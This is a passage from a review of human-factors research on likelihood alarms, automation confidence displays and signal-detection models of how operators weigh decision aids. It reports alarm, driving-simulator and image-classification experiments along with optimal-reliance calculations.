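| All alarms answered | 54% | 37% |

With the two-state alarm, participants answered true and false alarms about equally often because they could not tell them apart. With the likelihood alarm, they answered fewer alarms overall but more of the true ones, and the improvement for true alarms was larger when the workload was high. Under the scoring scheme, answering was the better choice for any alarm with more than about a 14% chance of being true, ignoring the time taken from other tasks. Participants should therefore have answered every two-state alarm (18% were true) and, with the likelihood alarm, every red alarm (88%) and no yellow ones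 (5%). The likelihood alarm brought them closer to this best policy.

Wiczorek and Manzey used the simulated chemical plant with 60 participants in four groups. Two groups had a two-state alarm and two had a likelihood alarm. In each pair, one group could check a container before deciding. About 30 of every 100 containers were faulty. Both systems flagged the same 68 containers, of which 43% were faulty. The likelihood alarm marked 16 of them red (88% faulty) and 52 amber (29% faulty). Participants earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost two for each wrong decision about a container.

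Participants who couldn't check answered about two thirds of the two-state alarms. With the likelihood alarm, they answered 99% of red alerts and 31% of amber ones, and they made significantly fewer wrong decisions. The average response rates imply that nearly all the improvement came from fewer needless repairs, although Wiczorek and Manzey attribute it to a fall in both kinds of error. At those rates, participants with the two-state alarm would have repaired about 26 sound containers and ignored alerts for about 10 faulty ones, compared with about 13 and 10 with the likelihood alarm.

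When participants could check, they made equally few wrong decisions with either system. The check was quick and always revealed the truth, so the alarm level could do little to improve accuracy.

### Attention for other tasks

Even where the levels didn't improve decisions, they could save time. Wiczorek and Manzey found that participants with the two-state alarm checked 92% of alerts before acting. Those with the likelihood alarm also checked 92% of amber alerts, but they checked only 37% of red ones, repairing the rest without checking. That comes to roughly 54 checks instead of 63. Participants with the likelihood alarm also completed more correct orders, whether or not they could check. Those who couldn't check presumably saved time by making fewer repairs.

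Other experiments haven't found this benefit. Sorkin and colleagues found no effect on tracking. Wickens and Colcombe compared two-state and three-state alerts in two traffic display experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The added state, an amber alert or the spoken word "traffic", marked aircraft predicted to pass three or four miles away, close to the limit for a conflict. It did not improve the pilots' overall ability to detect conflicts in either experiment. At the higher criterion, tracking error was about 7% worse with three states. The added state also sped up responses when tracking was easy and slowed them when it was hard, whereas Sorkin and colleagues had found a benefit only when tracking was hard. Colcombe's dissertation, whose four experiments appear to include these two, also concludes that likelihood alerts did not offset the drawbacks of a lower threshold.

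Wiczorek and Manzey object that this display graded alerts by distance instead of likelihood. The counts only partly support this objection, because red alerts were true 81% of the time in the first experiment and 71% in the second, compared with about 50% for amber. A better explanation may be that pilots still have to check the traffic when an amber alert has an even chance of being true, so the extra level spared them few interruptions.

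Two later experiments with the chemical plant, covered below, also found no effect on orders. Neither allowed checking, so they didn't test the situation where a likelihood alarm should save the most time. The evidence for better decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence for better use of attention, which comes mainly from one experiment with 15 people per group.

### More levels or a higher threshold

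If two alert levels are better than one, three might be even better. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared alarms with two, three and four states, counting silence as a state. The 44 students could not check the containers but knew the predictive value of each level. All three systems flagged 68 of 100 containers.

| System and level | Alerts | Share true | Alerts answered |
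|---|---|---|---|
| Two states: red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three states: red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three states: yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four states: red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four states: amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four states: yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with four states and the most with two. As the response rates in the earlier experiment suggested, the improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and the number of faulty containers left unrepaired didn't differ significantly.

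The students with four states had treated yellow almost like silence and answered most amber and red alerts, so they were using the system much like a two-state alarm with a higher threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020) tested this explanation in *Do we really need more stages?* by adding such an alarm to the comparison, which had 60 students in four groups. The new alarm sounded only for containers that the four-state system would have marked amber or red, and 69% of its alarms were true.

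It led to the best discrimination between faulty and sound containers and the fewest missed faults, even though it was designed to leave about seven of the 30 faulty containers unreported, compared with about one for the other systems. Students answered all of its alarms, so they missed only those seven or so faults. With the low-threshold alarm in the 2014 comparison, they had answered only 38 of 68 alerts, which implies about 14 missed faults. In the new comparison, the four-state alarm gave significantly better discrimination than the low-threshold two-state alarm, but the three-state alarm did not.

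The two papers should not count as independent evidence, because they share three alarm systems and their group sizes are consistent with an overlap in participants. The scoring also favoured the higher threshold. With 30% of containers faulty and equal penalties for both errors, the optimal β is 2.3. The higher threshold has a β of about 1.3 and the lower one about 0.2, far below the optimum. An experiment with equal penalties can't show that safety systems should have higher thresholds, because a miss in those systems is usually much worse than a false alarm.

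More than four states seem to add little. In *The more the better?*, Balaud and Manzey (2015) tested 48 people and found more correct decisions with four or five states than with three, but no significant difference between four and five. Zirk and colleagues describe a similar result from Shurtleff (1991), whose participants identified shapes as friends or foes. Systems with four and eight levels were better than a two-state system, but those with four, six and eight levels didn't differ. Neither experiment included a two-state alarm with a higher threshold, so the gains could again have come from operators ignoring the lowest level.

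### Ignored low-level alerts

The main danger of a likelihood alarm is that operators will ignore low-level alerts. In the worked example, 341 of the 841 detected events trigger only an amber alert. An operator who ignores amber alerts would respond to 50% of all events, compared with 84% for one who answers every alert.

The experiments show that operators ignore low-level alerts. In the four-state system, about six of the 30 faulty containers fell in the yellow level, and students answered one yellow alert in 34. Zirk and colleagues report that 10 of the 14 students using this system ignored at least 90% of yellow alerts. The results of Bustamante and Bliss fit a weaker tendency to ignore them. If participants answered nearly all the red alarms, they must have answered about a quarter of the yellow ones.

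Even so, no experiment described here found that operators missed more events overall with a likelihood alarm than with a two-state alarm set to the same low threshold. Operators with the two-state alarm also ignored many alerts, but they could not tell which were most likely to be false. With the likelihood alarm, operators mainly ignored alerts at the level where fewer were true. As a result, participants in the 2005 experiment answered 24 percentage points more of the true alarms.

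Operators also ignore far fewer low-level alerts when they can check them. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants checked 92% of amber alerts, although 71% of them were false. Manzey and colleagues found similar caution with two-state alarms. When 90% of alarms were true, students often acted without checking and accepted a 10% risk of a needless repair. When only 10% were true, they seldom accepted a 10% risk of missing a fault, even though both errors carried the same penalty. But the checks in these studies were easy and always gave the right answer. Wiczorek and Manzey describe an experiment by Bustamante (2008) in which checking left at least 12% uncertainty, and participants did not benefit from the likelihood alarm.

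Operators would face a harder test in real work, where base rates are low. If the base rate in the worked example fell from 10% to 1%, only 18% of red alerts and 2.5% of amber ones would be true. Red alerts would then be about as unreliable as the yellow ones that students ignored. A designer could raise the red threshold to make red alerts more reliable, but more of the real events would then appear as amber.

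Ignoring yellow alerts was also the best choice under the students' payoffs, since 82% were false and both errors carried the same penalty. It is uncertain whether operators would ignore them as readily if a miss could destroy an aircraft. Zirk and colleagues doubt that designers would adopt a higher threshold in most safety systems, because designers could be held responsible for events that triggered no alarm. They recommend a four-state alarm as a compromise. Unlike a silent alarm, its lowest level still gives operators a reason to look when they have time.

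## Confidence updated case by case

An operator who knows only that an aid is right 86% of the time can't tell which recommendations will be wrong, and has to treat them all alike. A likelihood alarm sorts alerts into just a few levels, whereas a confidence rating gives the aid's estimate of the probability that it is right in each case. Some displays update this estimate as the case unfolds. Such ratings are possible because automation can often measure how good its evidence is. For example, fog scatters the laser pulses that an automated car uses to detect obstacles, so the car can lower its confidence as visibility drops.

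### When a rating can change the choice

Suppose an operator is right 70% of the time when working alone, and must either accept each recommendation or decide without it. The table compares two aids with well-calibrated confidence ratings, each right in 86 of 100 cases.

| | Ratings of 80% and 95% | Ratings of 50% and 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the higher rating | 40 (38 correct) | 80 (76 correct) |
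| Cases with the lower rating | 60 (48 correct) | 20 (10 correct) |
| Correct decisions if the operator always accepts | 86 | 86 |
| Correct decisions if the operator works alone when the rating is below 70% | 86 | 90 |

Ratings of 80% and 95% can't improve this operator's decisions, because even the more doubtful recommendations are better than the operator's own judgement. With ratings of 50% and 95%, the operator can work alone on the 20 doubtful cases and get 14 of them right instead of 10. The general formula is

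gain = s × (h − c)

where s is the share of cases with a rating below the operator's own chance of being right, c is the average rating in those cases, and h is the operator's chance of being right in them. Here the gain is 0.20 × (0.70 − 0.50), or 4 correct decisions in 100. For an operator who would otherwise accept everything, the rating must therefore sometimes fall below the operator's own chance of being right. For an operator who would otherwise ignore a poor aid, it must sometimes rise above it.

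An operator who rejects all advice rated 50% rejects ten correct recommendations along with ten wrong ones. This is the best policy here, though it may look like disuse. Rejecting all advice rated 80% would be a mistake, because working alone on the 60 doubtful cases would give 42 correct decisions instead of 48. Whether people are too quick to reject low-confidence advice therefore depends on how well they would do without it.

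The value of h must come from the doubtful cases rather than the operator's overall record, because fog may hamper the operator as much as it hampers the aid. The range of useful ratings is narrow when there are only two possible answers, because the more probable answer then has a probability of at least 50%. An operator who is right 55% of the time can therefore gain only from ratings between 50% and 55%.

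Confidence ratings are useful over a wider range when the operator can check the aid's answers. In the earlier example, where a check takes one minute and an unchecked error loses twenty, checking saves time on average whenever the aid's chance of being right is below 95%. Suppose the aid gives ratings of 90% in half of all cases and 99% in the other half. An operator who knows only the average, 94.5%, should check every case and will lose one minute each time. With the ratings, the operator can check only the 90% cases, which reduces the average loss to 36 seconds. If checking were impossible, these ratings would not change the operator's decisions, because both are well above the 70% below which this operator would do better alone.

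### Icing advice for pilots

Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, or lose lift, and pilots have little time to respond. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a display describing the icing condition, and nine had a display recommending what to do. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice, but inaccurate information made them handle it worse than pilots with no aid, especially when the display recommended an action. Pilots would therefore sometimes have done better relying on their own judgement, and a confidence rating for the aid that fell in those cases could have helped them.

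In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested ratings of this kind with 30 flight instructors. Each flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like an aircraft. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, helped them detect and handle icing. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

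The pilots who saw updated confidence ratings had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, so the ratings may have helped them after the initial decision as well as before it. A pilot who can see that the aid is unsure has less reason to persist with a failing response. This group also estimated the aid's accuracy better, even though the other group had been given an overall accuracy figure.

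The comparison group was told the aid's overall reliability, so the advantage can't have come merely from learning that the aid was fallible. But the display showed recent changes in confidence as well as its current level, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from a single rating and how much from seeing a trend. Ratings should also work best for operators like flight instructors, who are likely to have sound judgement of their own when the aid is wrong. Later experiments with vehicle-selection and ship-navigation tasks found no benefit from confidence ratings.

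In a simpler experiment, reported in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), people followed an aid's confidence ratings closely. Forty-one students looked for a target in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. The aid then stated its confidence that a target was present as 25%, 50% or 75%. These ratings were accurate, so 18 of every 24 images rated 75% contained a target. When the images were sharp, students reported a target in 34% of cases at the lowest rating, 52% at the middle one and 77% at the highest.

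Spain and Bliss also found a drawback. With sharp images, students wrongly reported a target in 26% of the empty images when the rating was 25%, but in 63% when it was 75%. Spain and Bliss compare this to automation bias, in which people rely on an aid's advice instead of examining the evidence. But it is best to report targets more readily when they are more common, so some rise in the false alarm rate was appropriate. The averages also imply only about four false alarms per student among six empty images at 75%, compared with about five among 18 at 25%.

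By the rule above, the students should have followed the ratings more closely. At a 50% rating, which gave them no help, they were right about 62% of the time with sharp images. At the 25% and 75% ratings, they were right about 70% of the time, but they could have been right 75% of the time by always reporting a target at 75% and never at 25%.

The students' responses also depended on how the aid was described. Spain and Bliss told some students that it was an advanced system and others that it was obsolete, although its ratings were equally accurate in both groups. With poor images and a 75% rating, students who thought the system was advanced reported a target in 85% of cases, compared with 74% for those who thought it was obsolete. Operators with a low opinion of an aid may therefore give its ratings less weight than their accuracy warrants.

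People also adjust how much control they give a robot according to how it assesses its own prospects. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), participants guided a robot through a grid and could switch between manual and automatic control. The time they spent in each mode was in line with the robot's assessments. They failed less often when the robot gave informed assessments than when it gave none.

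### Uncertainty displays in automated cars

Drivers of partly automated cars decide how much attention to give the road while the car is driving, rather than whether to accept separate recommendations. This is closer to deciding how often to check. An uncertainty display could therefore help by showing them when to look up, even if the automation drives better than they do in most conditions.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction*, used a driving simulator to test a display that showed a confused face with outstretched hands in unclear situations. Drivers did other tasks while the car drove itself, and its reliability was high in some drives and low in others. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision (the time before the car would hit an obstacle at its current speed). They also seemed more aware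 of the situation and of the automation's fallibility, and they rated their trust in the system higher.

Helldin and colleagues (2013) used a finer scale, with seven bars that filled as the automation's confidence rose. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) report in *Automation Transparency* that drivers with these bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks than drivers without them, but took over the driving faster when necessary. This is consistent with drivers saving their attention for when the automation is least certain.

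Kunze and colleagues ran a broader test with 34 drivers, about half of whom had an uncertainty display. The car drove itself along a simulated motorway at 70 miles per hour for 20 minutes while the drivers did a visual search task on a tablet. Visibility varied in four steps between about 1,000 metres and 90 metres. The display showed an animated heartbeat with a number that rose from 50 beats per minute in clear conditions to 140 in the thickest fog. The screen turned red for half a second at each increase. Near the end, in thick fog, the car prompted the driver to take over because of a stopped vehicle seven seconds ahead, while another car was passing on the right.

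| | With display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Time to the driver's first action | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |

Drivers with the display took over more safely and smoothly. The difference in how soon they acted was not significant, so the improvement probably came from knowing what was around them, not from reacting faster. Partway through the drive, Kunze and colleagues froze the simulation, blanked the screens and asked about the traffic. Drivers with the display answered more of these questions correctly.

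In the last 40 seconds before the takeover request, when the fog was thickest, drivers with the display also spent about 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road, and correspondingly less looking at the tablet, than in the previous 40 seconds, when visibility was good. The other drivers didn't significantly change how they divided their attention. Trust ratings also varied with visibility only in the group with the display. In clear conditions, that group's ratings were no higher than the other group's, unlike in the experiment by Beller and colleagues.

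The displayed heart rate depended only on visibility, so it gave drivers no information they couldn't get by looking through the windscreen. It must have helped either by drawing their eyes away from the tablet or by making clear that fog was a problem for the automation as well as for human drivers. A source of uncertainty that drivers can't see, such as a faulty sensor, would better test what the figure itself adds.

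The display also took up drivers' attention. They looked at it about 12% of the time before the takeover request, and they solved fewer search tasks than the other group even in clear conditions. They reported significantly more effort, although other workload ratings, including frustration, didn't differ significantly. In interviews, they said they disliked having to keep watching for changes. Unlike the drivers in the experiment by Helldin and colleagues, who gained time for other tasks, these drivers lost time.

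All drivers met the fog in the same order, and the automation failed only once, when the display showed the highest uncertainty. The experiment therefore can't show what happens if the automation fails while the displayed heart rate is low. Drivers who have learned to look away at such times might do worse than drivers with no display.

Other designs try to reduce the need to watch a screen. *Feeling Uncertain* (Krüger, Driessen and colleagues, 2020) describes a later experiment in which Kunze's group put the display in the driver's peripheral vision and added vibration for the highest level of uncertainty. Drivers' workload was significantly lower than with a display they had to look at directly, and they distributed their attention better and took over more safely.

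Krüger and colleagues tested a vibrating belt with 14 drivers. It vibrated on the side another vehicle was approaching from, and more strongly as the vehicle got closer. If the car's sensors couldn't determine the vehicle's lane, the vibration moved back and forth across the possible directions. Drivers understood this signal and used it when they needed it. It showed them what the automation was unsure about, unlike a heart rate for the whole system.

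Colour seems to work well for showing uncertainty on screens. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) showed videos of automated driving to 280 people in one online study and 238 in another, and found that colour conveyed uncertainty best. Participants only watched the videos, so we can't tell from these studies whether colour leads to safer takeovers.

### Continuous displays and selective cues

A rating that is always visible is easy to ignore. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, proposed prompting people only when they appear to depend on automation too much or too little. They define these errors by comparing the automation's chance of success, P_auto, with the person's own, P_man. What the person believes about each may differ from the truth. Over-trust occurs when

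believed P_auto > believed P_man, but actual P_auto < actual P_man

and under-trust occurs when both inequalities are reversed. This is a stricter test than asking whether trust is calibrated. An operator who is right 70% of the time and thinks that an 80% aid is right 95% of the time has miscalibrated trust, but should follow the aid anyway, so the definition doesn't count this as over-trust. The system doesn't need to ask people what they believe, because choosing the automation implies that they expect it to do better than they would. But it does need good estimates of the two actual probabilities.

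Okamura and Yamada tested the method for over-trust in an online drone simulator, where participants looked for potholes in road images. At each checkpoint, they could inspect the image themselves or use the drone's automatic inspection. An on-screen indicator always showed how reliable the automatic inspection was. For the first six checkpoints, the weather was good and the automation was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm reduced this to 50%, no better than chance. Participants had learned beforehand that people were right about 75% of the time on average, and in the storm their own inspections were right 86% of the time.

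One group had only the indicator. The other four groups also received a cue when they chose the automation in the storm, if they had already done so at either of the previous two checkpoints. The cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or a written message that the choice might not be a good idea. The results are for the 116 participants who completed at least 15 checkpoints.

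| Cue | Manual choices, good weather | Manual choices, storm | d′, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |

Participants who had only the indicator didn't significantly change their behaviour, although they could also see and hear the storm. All four groups with cues inspected more images themselves. Only the written message led to significantly better discrimination than no cue, and accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Inspecting every image themselves would have given participants an accuracy of about 86%, and even with the message they achieved less than half of the possible improvement. They had some reason not to inspect every image, because manual inspection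 took longer and they had a time limit. Participants could inspect 14 of the planned 22 checkpoints manually and still finish in time, based on Okamura and Yamada's estimates of how long each step would take.

The message may have worked because it advised people what to do, whereas the triangle and the tone indicated only that something was wrong. Participants who changed their choice after reading that it might be a bad idea may simply have obeyed, without forming a better estimate of the drone's reliability. Okamura and Yamada didn't ask participants to estimate reliability, so the experiment can't show whether their estimates improved. The experiment also relies on a system that can identify when a person would do better than the automation. Such a system could often assign the task itself, so the cue is mainly useful where people must keep the final choice.

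Differences in displays and circumstances may explain why the indicator failed when the displays for pilots and drivers helped. The heartbeat display combined a continuous rating with a cue by flashing red at every increase. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots were professionals who could see the consequences when a response to icing failed. The drone participants never learned whether an inspection was correct, and Okamura and Yamada suggest that they may not have had enough time to connect the indicator with the drone's performance. A continuous display may be enough for operators who know what it means and have reason to look at it.

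Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, add that constant cues can be annoying, particularly if a robot speaks them aloud. They also object that the earlier method reacts only to a person's recent wrong choices and takes no account of which tasks the person has seen the AI fail. Their own method uses a model trained on other people's choices. For each task, it predicts the probability that the person will choose the AI with a confidence rating (r_with) and without one (r_without). It then compares both with the AI's chance of success, p, and shows the rating if

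|r_without − p| − |r_with − p| > threshold

The rating therefore appears only when it should bring the person's choice sufficiently closer to p. A higher threshold means fewer ratings.

In the experiment, people read distorted text like that used by websites to tell humans from machines. For each of 60 images, they either typed the characters themselves or left them to an AI that was right half the time overall. Fukuchi and Yamada trained the model on data from 151 people, who saw ratings for a random selection of images, ranging from none to all of them. It predicted their choices with up to 82% accuracy. The researchers then tested the selective method on 52 new people. When ratings appeared at random, showing fewer of them made people worse at giving the AI the images it could read, but with the selective method, showing fewer made little difference.

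The comparison group came from the earlier data collection, so Fukuchi and Yamada didn't assign people at random to the two methods. Their rule is also flawed because it treats probability matching as ideal. If the AI has a 70% chance of success, the rule says a person should have a 70% chance of choosing it. But the right choice depends on the person's own ability, so someone who can read the image 95% of the time should never choose the AI at 70%, while someone who can read it half the time always should. The flaw probably did little harm in this experiment because most of the AI's estimated chances of success were close to 0% or 100%. It could matter more for an aid whose chances are often in between. Including the person's own chance of success, as Okamura and Yamada do, would fix it.

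Other models could also predict when people need help. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) simulates how people decide whether to use an automated assistant when searching drone images. The model bases each decision on memories of similar earlier cases, and its predictions matched human decisions well.

Operators could also request information themselves. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, compared two ways for a small robot to tell 30 drivers about events on the road. It either explained everything at once or gave the basic facts and waited for questions. Drivers found the version that waited more natural and quicker to respond, but they all used the other version first, so practice may have contributed. The messages also contained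 reasons instead of confidence ratings. People who trust an aid too much are the least likely to ask for a rating, which limits this approach as a remedy for overreliance.

Selective cues avoid that weakness, but operators may come to treat the absence of a cue as approval of their choice. The system then works like a two-state alarm for the operator's mistakes, and it can miss some. Neither Okamura and Yamada nor Fukuchi and Yamada tested whether people became less careful when no cue appeared.

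## How operators combine the signal with their own judgement

Operators lose useful information if they either accept an aid's answer without looking at the case or ignore the aid. Combining their own judgement with the aid's can be more accurate than relying on either alone. Signal detection theory gives an upper limit on that combined accuracy, and researchers have measured how close people come to it.

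### The best possible combination

Suppose that the operator and the aid each judge the strength of the evidence on a graded scale, that their errors are independent, and that the aid displays its reading. The best joint decision uses a weighted sum of the two readings, with each weight proportional to the discriminability of its source. The joint discriminability is then

d′(joint) = √[d′(operator)² + d′(aid)²]

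An operator with a d′ of 1.5 is right about 77% of the time alone, and an unbiased aid with a d′ of 2.95 is right 93% of the time. Together they can reach a d′ of 3.31, or about 95% correct. The exact weights matter little, since weighting the two readings equally still gives a d′ of 3.15, or about 94% correct.

Independence matters more. If the same fog or clutter misleads both, the random variation in their readings has a correlation ρ, and the formula becomes

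d′(joint)² = [d′(operator)² + d′(aid)² − 2ρ × d′(operator) × d′(aid)] / (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.3, the best joint d′ in the example falls to 3.02. At about 0.5 it falls to 2.95, the same as the aid alone, so the operator adds nothing and should follow the aid.

Many aids report only "event" or "no event". For these, researchers often use the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985. The operator still judges the evidence, but requires less of it to report an event after a "yes" from the aid and more after a "no". If events and non-events are equally common, both errors are equally bad and the aid has accuracy r for both answers, the ideal shift in the operator's cutoff is

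shift = ln[r / (1 − r)] / d′(operator)

This follows from the more general rule in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*. After a "yes" from the 93% aid, the odds of an event are 93 to 7, or about 13 to 1, so the operator should answer "no" only if their own evidence favours a non-event by more than 13 to 1. For an operator with a d′ of 1.5, each standard deviation of evidence changes the odds by a factor of about 4.5, so it takes about 1.7 standard deviations to outweigh the aid.

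The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases, of which the aid gets 930 right and 70 wrong.

| Operator's policy | Aid's errors corrected | Correct reports overruled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the aid | 54 | 211 | 773 |
| Shift the cutoff by half the ideal | 32 | 50 | 912 |
| Shift the cutoff by the ideal | 12 | 6 | 935 |
| Always follow the aid | 0 | 0 | 930 |

The ideal operator overrules this aid only about 18 times in 1,000 and is slightly more accurate than the aid. An operator who adjusts to the aid's reports half as much as the ideal operator catches more of the aid's errors, but also overrules so many correct reports that the two together are less accurate than the aid alone.

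### Operators shift too little

Experiments before 2017 had found that people shift their cutoffs in the right direction after an aid's report, but by less than they ideally should. Researchers call this a "sluggish" cutoff. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's performance with seven models of joint decision making to find out how much accuracy people lose by shifting too little.

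In three experiments, 113 people at an Australian university sorted speckled images into mostly orange and mostly blue. The analysis included 108 of them. Each pixel had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour, so the difference was hard to see. Participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that they knew to be right 93% of the time, and they learned after every image whether their answer was correct. In the first and third experiments, the aid gave a colour and a number, such as "Orange 2.14", and participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the second, it gave only the colour. In the third, participants also gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each error.

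The table gives the results for the three experiments together. A positive gap means the model would have achieved a higher d′ than the participants did.

| Model | How the pair reaches a decision | Gap in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Add the two graded readings, weighted by discriminability | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Add the two graded readings with equal weights | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Shift the cutoff by the ideal amount after each report | 0.69 |
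| No/no | Answer "no" only if both the person and the aid do | 0.46 |
| Best decides | Use only the answer of whichever is more accurate | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | Adopt the aid's answer in a random 93% of cases | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settle each disagreement by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

At this level of performance, a gap of 1.00 means making roughly nine errors in 100 decisions instead of three. The average hit and false alarm rates imply that participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. They would have done better still by copying the aid's answer every time.

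Probability matching came closest to predicting participants' accuracy, and Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use it for rough forecasts. But participants weren't using this strategy, because they overruled the aid much more often than someone using it would. According to a fitted model, their cutoffs moved 0.54 standard deviations from neutral after one answer from the aid and 0.60 after the other, about half the ideal shift of 1.19 in each case.

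Another account fitted the data equally well. It holds that each person adopts the aid's answer in a fixed share of disagreements, however sure they are of their own, rather than shifting a cutoff. To fit the data, these shares had to be spread evenly across participants, from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley found this less plausible than a caution that everyone shared.

*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which participants classified cases from numerical readings, with different groups given easier or harder versions. In the best-fitting model, people switched at random between applying a cutoff that depended on the aid's report and simply deferring to the aid. Like probability matching, random deference can't be more accurate than the person or the aid alone, whichever is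 better, because the person doesn't reserve their own judgement for the cases where it is most likely to be right.

### Ignored confidence ratings

In the 2017 experiments, showing participants the aid's numbers didn't reliably change how much the aid helped them. The aid raised their d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with numbers and by 0.55 in the one without.

Yet the numbers were very informative. Given the distributions from which Bartlett and McCarley drew them, the aid was right more than 99% of the time when the number was 2.14, but only 68% of the time when it was below 0.5. Numbers below 0.5 appeared in about 14% of cases, and those cases included two thirds of the aid's errors. Without doing any arithmetic or knowing about d′, participants would have been right about 95% of the time if they had followed the aid when the number was 0.5 or higher and judged alone when it was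 lower.

Participants may not have had enough chance to discover such a rule. Nobody told them what probability each number stood for, and 50 practice cases with the aid would have included only about seven ratings below 0.5. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) tested whether a clearer format would help by repeating the image task with the aid's certainty shown as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. A further experiment expressed it in words, with or without a spatial display. Performance was similar with every format and again matched some of the least efficient models. This is consistent with the sonar experiment by Fletcher and colleagues (2017), in which a likelihood display didn't improve detection.

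### Better aids, larger losses

If people always shift their cutoffs by a similar modest amount, the loss should grow as the aid improves, because a shift that is about right for a weak aid is far too small for a strong one. For an operator with a d′ of 1.5, the ideal shift is 0.3 standard deviations when the aid is right 60% of the time, 1.2 when it is right 85% of the time and 2.1 when it is right 96% of the time.

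Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids with these three levels of reliability. The 85% and 96% aids improved performance and the 60% aid did not. But relative to the ideal, participants did best with the 60% aid and fell far short with the most reliable one. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, explains that this doesn't show skill in using poor aids, because the ideal strategy for a nearly useless aid is to almost ignore it. Someone who gives every aid too little weight will therefore look efficient with a bad one. In the example, even perfect use of the 60% aid would raise the operator's accuracy only from 77% to 79%.

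The formula also predicts larger losses on harder tasks, because the operator's own d′ is in the denominator. If d′ falls from 1.5 to 1.0, the ideal shift with an aid that is 93% reliable rises from 1.7 standard deviations to 2.6. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) describes an experiment with 127 people that varied task difficulty and the aid's reliability. Performance fell furthest short of the ideal with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task, the conditions in which designers have most reason to provide an aid.

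Studies with abstract images may understate the problem. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) reports that people searching bags also fell far short of the ideal, and by much more than people in the earlier abstract tasks.

### Advisers with different accuracy and confidence

In the image task, participants had to give the right weight to only one aid, but operators may work with several, some of which may display high confidence without being accurate. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, tested how well people adjust to such differences. Their 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and answers within 10 degrees of the true direction counted as correct. On each trial, participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw an artificial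 adviser's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer.

Each participant worked with seven advisers for 54 trials each. Zonca and colleagues built the advisers around the participant's own record:

- Two were 20 percentage points more or less accurate than the participant.
- Two were equally accurate but 20 points more or less confident on average.
- Two had the participant's accuracy and average confidence, but in one, confidence closely tracked accuracy from case to case (a correlation of 0.7), and in the other it didn't track it at all.
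- One matched the participant in all three respects.

The 46 participants in the first experiment had to learn from feedback what each adviser was like. A Bayesian model calculated the best final answer from the information each participant had at that point.

Advice raised accuracy from 42% to 51% on average. The more accurate adviser helped participants most, raising their accuracy by 16 points, but they were still six points less accurate than that adviser and 12 points below the ideal. With the adviser whose confidence closely tracked its accuracy, they gained 11 points and were eight points below the ideal. As in the studies of reliability, participants fell furthest below the ideal when the advice was most useful.

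Participants moved on average 36% of the way from their own answer towards the adviser's. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants overall, so the average should have been close to 50%. Participants gave more weight to more accurate advisers, but the increase was only about a third as large as it should have been according to the model. An extra 20 points of confidence raised an adviser's weight almost exactly as much as an extra 20 points of accuracy. An aid that overstates its confidence could therefore gain as much influence as one that is more accurate.

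Participants also made less use of the adviser's confidence than of their own. Compared with the model, they underused case-to-case changes in the adviser's confidence about seven times as much as changes in their own. This is less extreme than the neglect of ratings in the image task, possibly because participants here rated their own confidence and saw the adviser's on the same scale, which made the two easy to compare.

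### Why operators fall short

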